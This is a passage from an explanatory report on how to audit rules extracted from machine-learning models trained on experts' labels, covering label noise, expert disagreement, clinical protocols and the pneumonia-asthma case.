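$R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and $R_s$ how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77). $G$ is the correlation between the two sums' predictions (0.68), and $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained (0.08). The formula scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist keeps only 77% of that, or 0.24, because the ratings stray from the psychologist's own weighted sum. But some of the straying is correct, which adds back 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. (The total, 0.29, differs slightly from the reported 0.28 because the inputs are averages.)

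The formula predicts better than the psychologist because it leaves out the psychologist's inconsistency. It also leaves out a little real knowledge, and both omissions make it an incomplete description of how the psychologist decides. The same could be true of a network trained on nurses' ratings and of any rules extracted from it.

### Rules that experts state and rules learned from their cases

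An auditor could ask the experts for their rules instead of using the formulas. Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, compared this approach with rule induction for 15 soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnose plants. A program learned the other set from a few hundred diseased plants labeled with the pathologists' diagnoses. On new cases, the learned rules ranked the right disease first about 98% of the time, compared with about 72% for the stated rules.

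Some of that gap may come from how the researchers converted descriptions into scores. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues explain that a stated rule could have significant symptoms, worth 80% of its score, and confirmatory symptoms, worth 20%. A plant with six of the seven significant signs of downy mildew and one of the two confirmatory ones scores 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. The researchers assumed the 80/20 split, so a pathologist's sound knowledge could still result in a poor rule.

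The learned rules also do not read like a pathologist's reasoning. One branch of the rule for purple seed stain requires normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, but does not mention purple. The rule only has to separate the disease from the others in the data, whereas a pathologist explaining the disease to a farmer would presumably start with the colour.

The stated and learned rules conflict for one leaf disease. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, forwards a note by Marion Edwards, who found that the stated rule for Phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The public version of the data had four cases with low rainfall and six with normal. A second file, from Michalski, had nine with normal and eight with high. Edwards could not determine whether the expert or the data was wrong. She also found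 that the public data listed 144 plants with normal stems as having fallen over, and concluded that someone had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". A pathologist would be right to reject a rule learned from that column, even though the training procedure and the diagnoses might both be sound.

Stated rules can also fail because the expert uses something that nobody recorded. Kovalerchuk, Ruiz and colleagues (1998), in *Prototype Internet consultation system for radiologists*, interviewed a radiologist about calcifications, the small calcium deposits that show up on breast X-rays. They described each case by 11 yes-or-no features, which gives 2,048 possible combinations. To avoid asking about every combination, they assumed that adding a suspicious feature never makes a case less suspicious. With three features, for example, learning that the first is enough by itself to make a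 case suspicious settles four of the eight combinations. They needed about 40 questions to classify all 2,048. Under one of the resulting rules, a case is highly suspicious if the calcifications are numerous, densely packed and markedly irregular in shape.

The researchers then compared the radiologist's rules with his own diagnoses in 30 cases. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025), which reviews this work, reports that the rules matched his diagnosis in 18. The other 12 diagnoses required features outside the 11. The interview had covered every combination of the recorded features, so more questions about them would not have helped. A network trained on his diagnoses and the same 11 features would lack the same information, and would have to fit those 12 cases using whatever recorded features happened to correlate with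 the missing ones.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues also learned rules from 156 cases, this time with labels based on pathology instead of the radiologist's opinion. One rule classified a case as malignant if there were more than 30 calcifications, in a volume above 5 cm³, with moderate density. It was right on every test case it covered, but the radiologist, whose own closest rule also required an irregular shape, called it "risky". His caution seems reasonable, since the study does not report how many test cases the rule covered. The 18 most reliable learned rules together were 96.6% accurate, but that figure excludes 68 cases they could not classify. The results table lists all three errors as cancers classified as benign.

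*Detecting and resolving inconsistencies between domain experts' different perspectives on (classification) tasks* (Sleeman, Moss and colleagues, 2012) describes how three intensive-care doctors resolved conflicts between their own rules and labels. Each doctor labelled hourly patient records on a five-point severity scale and also had a set of rules for the same scale. A program called INSIGHT ran the rules on the records and showed the doctor where the results differed from the labels. The doctor could then correct the data, change the label or rewrite the rule. By the end, each doctor's rules and labels agreed on about 97% of records. The three then wrote a common set of rules and revised their labels against it, again reaching about 97% agreement.

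This is a good way to produce consistent training data, but the 97% does not measure how well the doctors' initial rules described their decisions, because the doctors were free to change both the rules and the labels. A doctor who changes a label to fit a rule may be correcting a slip or erasing a sound judgement that the rule missed. An auditor who uses this method should therefore keep the original labels and a record of each change.

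### A written protocol as a third reference

Many professions also have written protocols, which an auditor can consult when an expert's statements and labels conflict. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) propose two measures for comparing a model with a protocol. They tested the measures on records of 768 women, with an outcome label showing whether each woman was diagnosed with diabetes within five years. Their protocol has two rules. A body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 with blood glucose of at least 126 means diabetes, and a BMI of at most 25 with glucose of at most 100 means healthy. The rules don't cover anyone else.

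The first measure, relative accuracy, is the share of the protocol's correct answers that the model also gets right. For case $i$, let $r_i$ be the protocol's answer, $y_i$ the label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. Then

$$\text{RA} = \frac{|\{i : r_i = y_i = \hat{y}_i\}|}{|\{i : r_i = y_i\}|}.$$

Sirocchi and colleagues trained one network normally and another that gave extra weight to cases the protocol classified correctly. Their ordinary accuracies were almost the same, 76.2% and 76.5%, but their relative accuracies were 90.3% and 96.5%. Out of every 1,000 patients the protocol got right, the first network would get about 97 wrong and the second about 35. This improvement is expected, because the second network was trained to get those patients right. The more useful finding is that two networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ this much in how often they misclassify patients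 the protocol got right.

The second measure, explanation similarity, compares the conditions of the rules that apply to each patient. It cuts each input into ranges at every threshold that appears in any of the rule sets, then marks each range 1 if the rule allows it and 0 if not. Suppose an extracted rule says "if glucose is at least 126, then diabetes", and the only thresholds are the protocol's:

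| Rule | BMI up to 25 | BMI 25–30 | BMI 30 or more | Glucose up to 100 | Glucose 100–126 | Glucose 126 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extracted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows match in four of six places, so the similarity for this patient is 0.67. The rule set's score is the average similarity over patients. Rules extracted from the second network were closer to the protocol at every length tested, from 2 to 12 rules.

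The score compares only conditions, so two rules with the same conditions and opposite answers would count as identical. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on patients whom the protocol and both networks classified correctly, and the second network's rules were still closer to the protocol. Neither measure can help with patients whom the protocol doesn't classify, such as anyone with a BMI of 27. A protocol can also be out of date, and experienced staff may have good reasons for departing from it.

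### When a specialist rejects a rule

A specialist who rejects an extracted rule may have found an error in the model, an input the model lacks, or a difference between how experts say they decide and how they actually do. Each needs a different fix, but the specialist's objection may sound the same in all three cases. An auditor can usually tell which it is by using the original labels and a second round of judgements.

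The auditor first runs the model on cases that meet the rule's conditions. If the model does not give the rule's answer, the extraction is at fault and the model may be fine. If it does, the auditor looks up the labels experts gave to similar past cases. A specialist then judges a sample of those cases again, mixed with others, without seeing the rule or the old labels. The specialist first sees only the model's inputs, then the full record.

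| Past labels | Specialist sees the model's inputs | Specialist sees the full record | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict the rule | Contradicts the rule | Contradicts the rule | Model error |
| Agree with the rule | Contradicts the rule | Agrees with the rule | Missing input |
| Agree with the rule | Agrees with the rule | Agrees with the rule | Gap between statement and practice |
| Agree with the rule | Contradicts the rule | Contradicts the rule | Wrong labels, or experts who disagree |

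The triage network has a rule that patients with very low oxygen readings can wait. The nurses' labels agree with it, but a nurse given only the three inputs would call these patients urgent. If she would change her answer on seeing in the full record that the finger clip had slipped, the auditor has found a missing input. The hospital then has to either record whether the clip was in place or stop the network from answering on such readings.

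A nurse might reject the rule "if heart rate is above 110 and age is 65 or over, then urgent" because she believes she pays no attention to age. The auditor can test this by giving her pairs of invented patients who differ only in age. If she consistently rates the older patient as more urgent, the rule describes her practice better than her own account does. The hospital's written protocol can help answer the separate question of whether age should count.

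For the last row of the table, the auditor should check the coding of the data, as Edwards did with the soybeans, and ask other specialists. Experts often differ, as eleven intensive-care consultants did when they labelled the same patients. If no past cases meet the rule, the labels cannot support it, and the auditor should treat the model's answer as a guess.

The procedure depends on a complete record, but a nurse's impression of a patient's colour or breathing may never have been written down. The auditor then can't tell a missing input from a wrong label, and may have to watch new patients arrive. One repeated judgement is also weak evidence, given how much the ratings of Hoffman's intelligence judge changed within days. The specialist should therefore see several cases of each kind, and some of them twice.

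## What do inconsistent expert labels do to the rules?

Specialists who label the same case often disagree, and a classifier trained on their labels learns the disagreement along with the expertise. Label noise is any departure of labels from the right answer or from one another, and it is common in medicine. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies that found a kappa of 0.34 among pathologists judging breast lesions, 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 among clinicians looking for pneumonia in X-ray reports.

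An auditor needs to know what causes the label noise as well as how much there is, because each cause changes the extracted rules differently. Experts make slips, use different cut-offs, act on information that nobody records, and sometimes share a mistaken belief.

### Slips

Suppose the triage nurses all follow the rule "if heart rate is above 110 and age is 65 or over, then urgent", but one label in ten is wrong at random because a nurse was tired or clicked the wrong box. If 20 patients in the training data meet the rule's conditions, two of them on average carry the label "can wait". The chance of exactly $k$ exceptions is

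$$P(k) = \binom{20}{k} \times 0.1^k \times 0.9^{20-k},$$

which gives a 12% chance of no exceptions and a 13% chance of four or more.

Four exceptions in 20 look like a sign that the rule lacks a condition, and a program that searches for one will probably find one. An input that is unrelated to urgency and true of half the patients has the same value for all four exceptions with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With ten such inputs, the chance that at least one has the same value for all four is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. A program that looks for rules without exceptions might then return "if heart rate is above 110, age is 65 or over, and the patient did not arrive at a weekend, then urgent". A reviewer could easily invent a reason for the extra condition.

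More cases cure this problem. If 200 patients meet the original conditions, about 20 will be exceptions, and an irrelevant input would put all 20 on the same side about once in 500,000 times. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) shows more generally that many popular tree-growing programs withstand noise that is equally likely in both directions, provided the sample is large. The reason is easy to see for programs that choose questions by the Gini index, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of urgent cases in a group. The index is zero when all cases in a group have the same label, and a question's gain is the amount by which it lowers the average index. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, then

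$$\text{gain}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2\varepsilon)^2 \times \text{gain}_{\text{clean}}.$$

Label noise reduces every question's gain by the same proportion, so the best question stays the best. The gain falls to 64% of its value without noise when 10% of labels are noisy, 16% at 30% and 4% at 40%. In a small sample, irrelevant questions also gain a little by chance, and noise does not shrink these chance gains in the same way.

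### Different cut-offs and different signs

Now suppose the nurses make no mistakes, but one treats patients with a fast pulse as urgent from age 65 and the other does so from age 70. They split 300 such patients between them at random: 100 aged 60 to 64, 100 aged 65 to 69, and 100 aged 70 to 74. The nurses disagree only about the middle group, so about half of those patients are labelled "urgent". Any single cut-off from 65 to 70 contradicts about 50 of the 300 labels, so a program that picks the cut-off with the fewest errors could return any of them, depending on chance. It could return 67, which neither nurse uses. Labelling more patients does not help, because the new labels contain the same conflict.

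A longer tree can make matters worse. It can isolate the patients aged 65 to 69, half of whom are labelled urgent, and then split them on another input that predicts the label. If the nurse with the lower cut-off mostly works nights and the model has arrival time as an input, the tree will split on whether the patient arrived at night. The resulting rule describes the labels accurately, but it reflects the staff rota rather than the patients' urgency.

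Voting can produce a rule that no expert holds, even when every expert is perfectly consistent. Suppose one specialist calls a patient urgent if oxygen is low, a second if the pulse is fast, and a third if the patient is 65 or over, and a hospital trains its model on their majority vote. Each sign adds one vote for "urgent", so the voted labels always follow the rule "urgent if at least two of these three signs are present". An extraction program would recover this m-of-n rule with 100% accuracy and 100% fidelity, and it would look like a sensible clinical score. But the rule labels a patient with dangerously low oxygen and no other sign as not urgent, which would alarm the oxygen specialist.

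If each sign is present in half the patients, independently of the others, any two of these specialists agree on only half the patients, which is a kappa of 0. But the voted labels contain no noise, and someone who receives only those labels cannot tell that the experts disagreed.

### Things that nobody recorded

A third nurse sees 200 patients under 65 with a fast pulse and rates the 60 pale ones as urgent. Nobody records pallor, so some patients have identical records but different labels. A tree that classifies all 200 as able to wait makes 60 errors. Suppose the hospital records arrival by ambulance, and 40 of the pale patients and 35 of the others came that way. A tree that classifies only the ambulance arrivals as urgent is wrong about those 35 and about the 20 pale patients who came another way, for 55 errors in total. The rule extracted from this tree uses ambulance arrival, which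 the nurse ignored, in place of pallor.

In a table of labels, missing information looks the same as random slips until the nurse judges the same patient again and gives the same answer. In practice the causes are mixed. In *Resolving Differences of Opinion between Medical Experts*, Sleeman, Kostadinov and colleagues statistically modelled the labels of the three intensive-care doctors who reconciled their rules and labels with INSIGHT. They found that the doctors followed distinctly different rules and that each occasionally failed to apply their own.

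### Eleven consultants and sixty patients

The most direct evidence on what such disagreement does to trained models comes from a later, larger exercise by the same Scottish research group. Sleeman and colleagues asked twelve senior intensive-care doctors in Glasgow to grade 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), and eleven did so. Each record gave the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, the oxygen supplied, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and heart rate. On average, a pair of doctors gave different grades to about 32 of the 60 records, or about 28 when one doctor who disagreed with nearly everyone is left out. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.383.

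Sylolypavan and colleagues then trained one random forest on each consultant's labels. They first measured how well each forest reproduced its own consultant's labels on cases held out of training, a property they call learnability. The F1 scores, which in the form used here equal the share of cases classified correctly, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A low score could mean that the consultant applied a rule inconsistently, used a rule too complicated to learn from 60 cases, or relied on something outside the six measurements. A high score does not mean that the consultant was right, because a forest could perfectly reproduce the labels of a consultant who graded every patient C.

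The next test used 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, each from the last hour before a patient either left intensive care alive or died there, with half the records from each group. The eleven forests' grades for the same patients differed widely. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.255, with individual pairs ranging from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was somewhat better on the patients who died (Fleiss' kappa 0.267) than on those who went home or to a ward (0.174). Single decision trees and two other kinds of model gave comparable results, so the disagreement probably did not come from the forests' design.

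Two consultants whose labels were among the easiest to learn still disagreed with each other. Of the 60 records, one graded two as C and six as E, while the other graded 22 as C and one as E. The forests trained on their labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.27 on the Bern data. These doctors seem to have had different cut-offs, and Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be clinically useful and worth keeping.

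A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 against the Swiss outcomes. The score was 0.438 when the vote included only the more learnable consultants, those whose own models had scored above 0.7. The researchers recommend checking learnability before taking a vote.

That advice has weaker support than the two scores appear to give it. The consultants graded severity, but the models were tested against outcomes. The researchers counted A as a prediction of discharge and E as a prediction of death, so every B, C or D was marked wrong. Choosing randomly between A and E would have scored 0.5, which is better than either model. A vote that produces many middle grades would score badly on this test even if those grades were sound judgments of severity.

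A second test on 1,064 of the Swiss patients illustrates this worry. It averaged each model's grades over the five hours before discharge or death. With strict cut-offs for turning the average into an outcome, more learnable consultants tended to have more accurate models (a correlation of 0.64). With lenient cut-offs, under which any average up to C counted as discharge, the correlation was −0.51, and the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. The sample is also tiny. A learnability score of 0.70 from 60 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.82, so chance alone could move several consultants across the threshold. The evidence for low agreement among the models is much stronger than the evidence that selecting consultants by learnability fixes it.

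### Longer lists, different conditions

Experimenters can measure the effect of noise on rules directly by corrupting labels on purpose. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, did this with five datasets in which people's judgement had shaped the labels. They asked specialists which classes people tend to confuse and swapped labels only between those, so at the 10% setting just 6.8% of the land-cover labels were wrong. They then grew decision trees and counted the leaves, and so the rules:

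| Dataset | No added noise | 10% setting | 40% setting | 10% setting, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover from satellites | 188 | 322 | 468 | 145 |
| Credit approval | 76 | 100 | 127 | 58 |
| Country roads | 178 | 281 | 433 | 99 |
| Outdoor scenes | 45 | 138 | 255 | 52 |
| Bush fire severity | 576 | 582 | 590 | 174 |

At the 10% setting, the number of rules for outdoor scenes tripled. The land-cover tree grew by 71%, while its accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 80.8%. A specialist reading that tree would have 134 more rules to check, many of them presumably added to fit wrong labels, and would see little sign of this in the accuracy figure.

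The last column shows the effect of filtering the cases before training. The filter deletes a case if three learning methods, each trained on other cases, all fail to predict its label. Filtering made the trees much shorter, but it also removed many good labels. At the 5% setting on land cover, it deleted about 266 cases, but the researchers had corrupted the labels of only 92 of them. Some of the others may have been genuine exceptions.

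In the fire data, the filters treated almost all of the original labels as errors, apparently because people's rankings of each day's fire severity were too subjective or too hard to predict from the weather. Even before the researchers added any noise, a filter that deleted a case when two of the three methods failed kept only 49 of 972 days with a fire. It kept practically none of the 16 days with the two most severe grades, so any rules about severe fires would have been lost too.

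Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, tested rule learners on artificial data for which the true rule was known. With 30% of labels flipped at random, the accuracy of an ordinary decision tree fell from 100% to 69.9%, about what it would score if it copied every wrong label. The accuracy of RIPPER, an established rule-induction program, fell from 98.4% to 70.3%. Phua's own program, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial rules, started lower at 92.3% but fell only to 87.4%. However, its accuracy was a poor guide to whether it had found the right rule. For the most complicated rules, it recovered a rule logically equivalent to the true one only 24% of the time, although its accuracy never fell below 85% in that experiment.

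A rule that summarises many cases can average out moderate label noise, but only up to a point. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) studied rules that decide who may have access to what. On the requests the rules covered, the F1 score for granting access fell from 0.93 with clean labels to 0.62 with 25% noise. At that level, the rules no longer clearly outperformed a conventional model at avoiding wrongful refusals.

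These experiments mostly fit rules directly to the noisy labels. Extracting rules from a trained network may help, because the network always gives the same answer to the same input. A surrogate fitted to those answers is therefore exposed to random slips only where the network has memorised them. Neural networks can be fairly resistant to such slips. Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022, *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*) flipped some of the "good quality" and "bad quality" labels that experts had given to recordings of the pulse signal from a finger clip, and two neural networks lost less accuracy than two older kinds of model. A network doesn't protect against the nurses' conflicting age cut-offs in this way, because they are a regular pattern that it can learn.

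Noise can also change which conditions matter, sometimes without changing accuracy. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* reports the effects of flipping 25 labels in a set of stroke records, with patients chosen by age to mislead the model. The labels record outcomes, not expert opinion. A random forest's performance stayed almost the same, but in the explanations from SHAP, gender replaced body mass index as the second most important input, and LIME now put gender and type of work first. These changes were deliberate, so random slips in the same number of labels might have less effect.

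The labels for a rule's conditions can also be noisy. A concept bottleneck model predicts features that a person can name, such as "grey back", then classifies a case by a weighted sum of those features. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained such models to identify 200 bird species with a share of the feature labels flipped at random. With 20% of labels flipped, the ranking of the most important features for one sparrow species stayed largely the same. With 40% flipped, features such as "grey back" lost nearly all their weight, and irrelevant features gained weight. The model's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%.

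Noisy labels did most of their damage to about 23% of the features, which included all five of the most influential features for 189 of the 200 species. Correcting the predicted features by hand did not repair the model, because it had also learned the wrong weights. With every feature corrected, the model trained on clean labels was right 99.8% of the time, while the one trained with 40% noise was right only 53.1% of the time. Similarly, an auditor who only checks that each condition in a rule is true of the patient would miss a fault in how the rule combines them.

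Refitting helps an auditor see which conditions depend on a few doubtful labels. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that models trained on noisy clinical labels can do well on average while individual patients face what they call a "lottery of mistakes". To estimate each patient's risk, they train many models, each on a plausible version of the data with the noise removed. An auditor could extract rules from each model and count how often each condition appears. In the slip example, the weekend condition should disappear from many of the rule lists, while pulse and age remain. However, the method requires an assumption about how the errors arose. If the auditor assumes random slips, a disagreement over cut-offs will remain in most versions of the data.

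### What remains visible after the labels are combined

Most projects need one label per case and have to combine the experts' answers somehow. Researchers usually compare the methods by the accuracy of the final model. For an audit, it matters more whether someone can still find out who disagreed and why:

| Method | What an auditor can still see | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label per case | Who disagreed, how close the vote was, each expert's rule |
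| Adjudication | The agreed label, and the arguments if someone recorded them | The first labels, unless someone kept them |
| One model per expert, then combined | Each expert's model and its weight | Any expert who would defend the combined rule as their own |
| One rule set per expert | Each expert's conditions, and where they conflict | A single answer for disputed cases |

Majority vote is easy to apply and works well against independent mistakes. Montani and Cappozzo (2025), in *Stacking Model-Based Classifiers for Dealing With Multiple Sets of Noisy Labels*, object that it discards how uncertain each label is. A vote of six to five produces the same label as a vote of eleven to none. Keeping the counts would take almost no extra work, but they would not show that three specialists had each looked at a different sign.

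In adjudication, experts discuss the cases on which they differ. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 experts work through 4,543 disputed segments of sleep recordings. Two experts scoring such recordings typically agree about 83% of the time. The experts had to support their answers by citing rules from the official scoring guidelines and the evidence for each. An auditor can use this record to compare an extracted rule with the reasons experts gave for similar cases.

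Discussion can introduce distortions of its own. In trial meetings with three sleep technologists, the group tended to favour whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert, so the researchers hid participants' identities in the final system. Some disagreements disappeared as soon as someone changed how the signal was displayed, which suggests that the experts had in effect been judging different pictures. Discussion may also produce only partial agreement. Sleeman and colleagues had five pairs of the Glasgow doctors discuss 11 disputed records through a website. The pairs agreed fully on seven and reduced their differences on the other four.

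A third approach trains a separate model on each expert's labels. Schaekermann and colleagues describe earlier work on eye disease in which a group of such models outperformed a single model trained on majority labels, when both were judged against adjudicated labels. Montani and Cappozzo average the models' parameters into a single model, giving less weight to experts who seem less reliable. The auditor can inspect each model before they are merged, but averaging can again produce a rule that none of the experts uses. If the two nurses' models had equal weight, the merged cut-off would be near 67.5.

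The fourth option is to keep each expert's rules separate. For the two nurses, the auditor would have one rule with a cut-off of 65, another with a cut-off of 70, and a list of the 100 patients whom the two rules treat differently. The emergency department can then decide which cut-off it wants. This option is the most informative of the four, but it requires enough labels from each expert, and sixty cases spread over five grades are too few for a reliable rule set. Eleven rule sets are also a lot to read, and the auditor still has to extract the network's rules and compare them with each expert's.

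Research on language labelling supports keeping a record of each expert's labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that labellers differ in how often they use each label, and it treats disagreement about the meaning of sentences as partly a stable trait of each labeller. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examined the reasons people gave when judging whether one sentence follows from another. People who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label, but choosing the same label was a weaker sign of shared reasoning. If medical experts behave similarly, they may be following several different rules even when they all choose the same label.

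### A bias that everyone shares

All these methods need some disagreement among the labels. Suppose instead that every nurse at the hospital believes a fast pulse in a woman under 50 is usually caused by anxiety. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are women under 50 with a fast pulse, and the nurses label all of them "can wait". Ten of the 50 have a blood clot in the lung.

The nurses agree perfectly about these women, so kappa does not reveal a problem, and their labels are easy to learn. A network with sex among its inputs learns the pattern, and an extraction program returns the rule "if the patient is a woman under 50 with a heart rate above 110, then can wait". The rule is wrong for one woman in five, but it matches both the labels and the network for all 50 women, so its accuracy and fidelity are both 100%. Neither figure takes account of what was wrong with the patient. The hospital then asks an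 experienced nurse to review the rule, and she approves it because she holds the same belief.

Adding more labellers and taking a majority vote reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If three nurses each make independent errors on 10% of cases, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%, and with five nurses the figure is 0.9%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong on 10% of cases no matter how many nurses vote. Montani and Cappozzo state that their method assumes each person labels independently. That may not be true of people who trained together or who follow the same out-of-date protocol.

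One-sided errors can also harm a model more than random ones. Ding and colleagues compared label flips in both directions, which imitate fatigue, with flips in one direction, which imitate a biased labeller. When fewer than 10,000 of the roughly 78,000 training labels were wrong, random flips harmed the network they examined less than the same number of one-sided flips. Labelling bad recordings as good did more damage than labelling good ones as bad, probably because it undermined a strict definition of good quality.

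Testing a classifier on labels from the same source as its training labels can entirely hide the damage done by labeling errors. In *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find tartar on dental X-rays, using boxes that one dentist had drawn around each deposit and a second had checked. They then enlarged all the training boxes by the same factor, as if every dentist drew them too large. When the training boxes had twice the correct area, the network's detection score on accurate test boxes fell from 0.77 to 0.24. When the test boxes were enlarged in the same way, the score did not drop significantly, even at 60 times the correct area.

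The fall to 0.24 overstates what the network had lost. It was still finding the tartar, but a box with twice the correct area overlaps the correct box by half at best, and half is the minimum for a detection to count. The researchers also imitated three dentists who labelled inconsistently, one drawing accurate boxes, one drawing them 20% too large and one 20% too small. The score on equally inconsistent test labels dropped to 0.74, while the score on accurate test labels did not fall significantly until the deviation reached 30%. Inconsistent test labels therefore made the network look slightly worse than it was, while consistently biased ones had made it look far better.

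To detect the nurses' belief about young women, an auditor needs evidence that did not come from people who share it. The later diagnoses of the 50 women would expose the error, and a reviewer trained elsewhere might too. If the whole profession holds the belief, only the diagnoses would expose the error, and some may be missing because patients who were told to wait gave up and went home.

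## Can domain experts tell a sound rule from a faulty one?

In the imaginary hospital, an experienced nurse approved a dangerous rule because she shared the belief behind it. In the best-known real case, people caught the fault. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project trained models on patient outcomes to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that one program learned the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

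The rule matched the records, in which asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients. They did so because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

### Who caught the asthma rule, and what they did

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the people building the models noticed the asthma rule first, and he remarks that questioning it takes no background in medicine. Explaining it did take medical expertise. When the model builders asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, the doctors thought it was probably a real pattern and attributed it to the fast, aggressive treatment that asthmatics receive. They added that asthmatics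 probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

The asthma rule came from rule induction on the patient records, not from the project's most accurate model, a neural network. On one dataset the network ranked patients by risk better than logistic regression did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without asthmatics or removing asthma from the inputs. But they could not read the network, so they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, because a person could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

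Their caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It too gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, as well as to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana also names heart disease. He believes the old network had learned these patterns too, but nobody could object to the ones for chest pain and heart disease because the rule program had produced no rules about them.

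He also points out that the asthma pattern is appropriate for some purposes. For example, an insurer estimating how much money to set aside for patients who survive would want the model to use it. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the model is for to judge whether such a rule is sound.

### Expert-augmented machine learning

The asthma rule came to light because someone happened to read it and was puzzled. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, turned this kind of review into a procedure:

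1. Train RuleFit, which collects candidate rules from an ensemble of trees and keeps the most useful ones.
2. For each rule, find the patients who meet its conditions. Show clinicians a summary of this subgroup beside the same summary for all patients.
3. Ask each clinician to rate the subgroup's risk on a five-point scale, from much lower than average to much higher, without revealing how many of its members died.
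4. Average the ratings and rank the rules by perceived risk. Rank them again by the share of patients who actually died.
5. Subtract the clinicians' rank from the data's rank. A large difference in either direction marks a disputed rule.
6. Refit the model, either dropping the most disputed rules (the "hard" version) or shrinking their weights (the "soft" version).

Suppose RuleFit produces 40 rules from the triage records, and one covers patients with an oxygen saturation below 70%. The nurses labelled only 5% of these patients urgent, because most of the readings came from a slipped finger clip. When the rules are ranked from least to most urgent, this one is 3rd in the data. Clinicians who see only the summary of the readings rank it 40th, so the difference is 3 − 40 = −37.

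In the soft version, the refitting program pays a penalty for every weight it uses:

$$\lambda \sum_k \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k + 4s_{\max}}\right) c_k^2.$$

Here $c_k$ is the weight of rule $k$, $\Delta_k$ is the difference between its two ranks, $s_k$ is the standard deviation of its ratings, and $s_{\max}$ is the largest $s_k$ of any rule. The analyst sets $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, $s_k$ is 0.5 and $s_{\max}$ is 1.5, the oxygen rule's multiplier is 1 + 37/6.5, or about 6.7, compared with 1 for an undisputed rule. The oxygen rule can therefore keep a large weight only if it greatly improves the fit.

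Hiding the death rates is a good feature of the design because clinicians have to state the risk before seeing them, so they can't adjust their answer to suit the rule. If they read "saturation below 70%, can wait" first, they might start looking for a reason why it could be true.

However, the procedure compares the clinicians' ratings with the data, not with the model. Suppose 20% of the patients covered by a rule die, compared with 10% of all patients, and the clinicians correctly rate the group as high-risk. If other rules covering the same patients already push the model's estimate to 30%, this rule will have a negative weight to bring the estimate back down. The clinicians have then confirmed that the patients are high-risk, but they have not checked the rule's effect in the model.

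### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

Gennatas and colleagues tried the method on 24,508 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital, with death in hospital as the outcome label. RuleFit produced 126 rules from 17 inputs, and 15 clinicians rated all of them. On the whole, subgroups that the clinicians rated as riskier did have higher death rates. The researchers then examined the 12 most disputed rules, six in each direction:

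| What the rules describe | Rules | Clinicians' estimate of risk | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coma score, fast pulse | 1 | Too high | Miscoded coma scores |
| Low coma score, slower pulse | 3 | Too high | None given |
| Old age, few other problems | 2 | Too high | Clinicians' error |
| High urea or bilirubin in the blood | 4 | Too low | Clinicians' error |
| High oxygen ratio | 2 | Too low | Missing values and a hidden factor |

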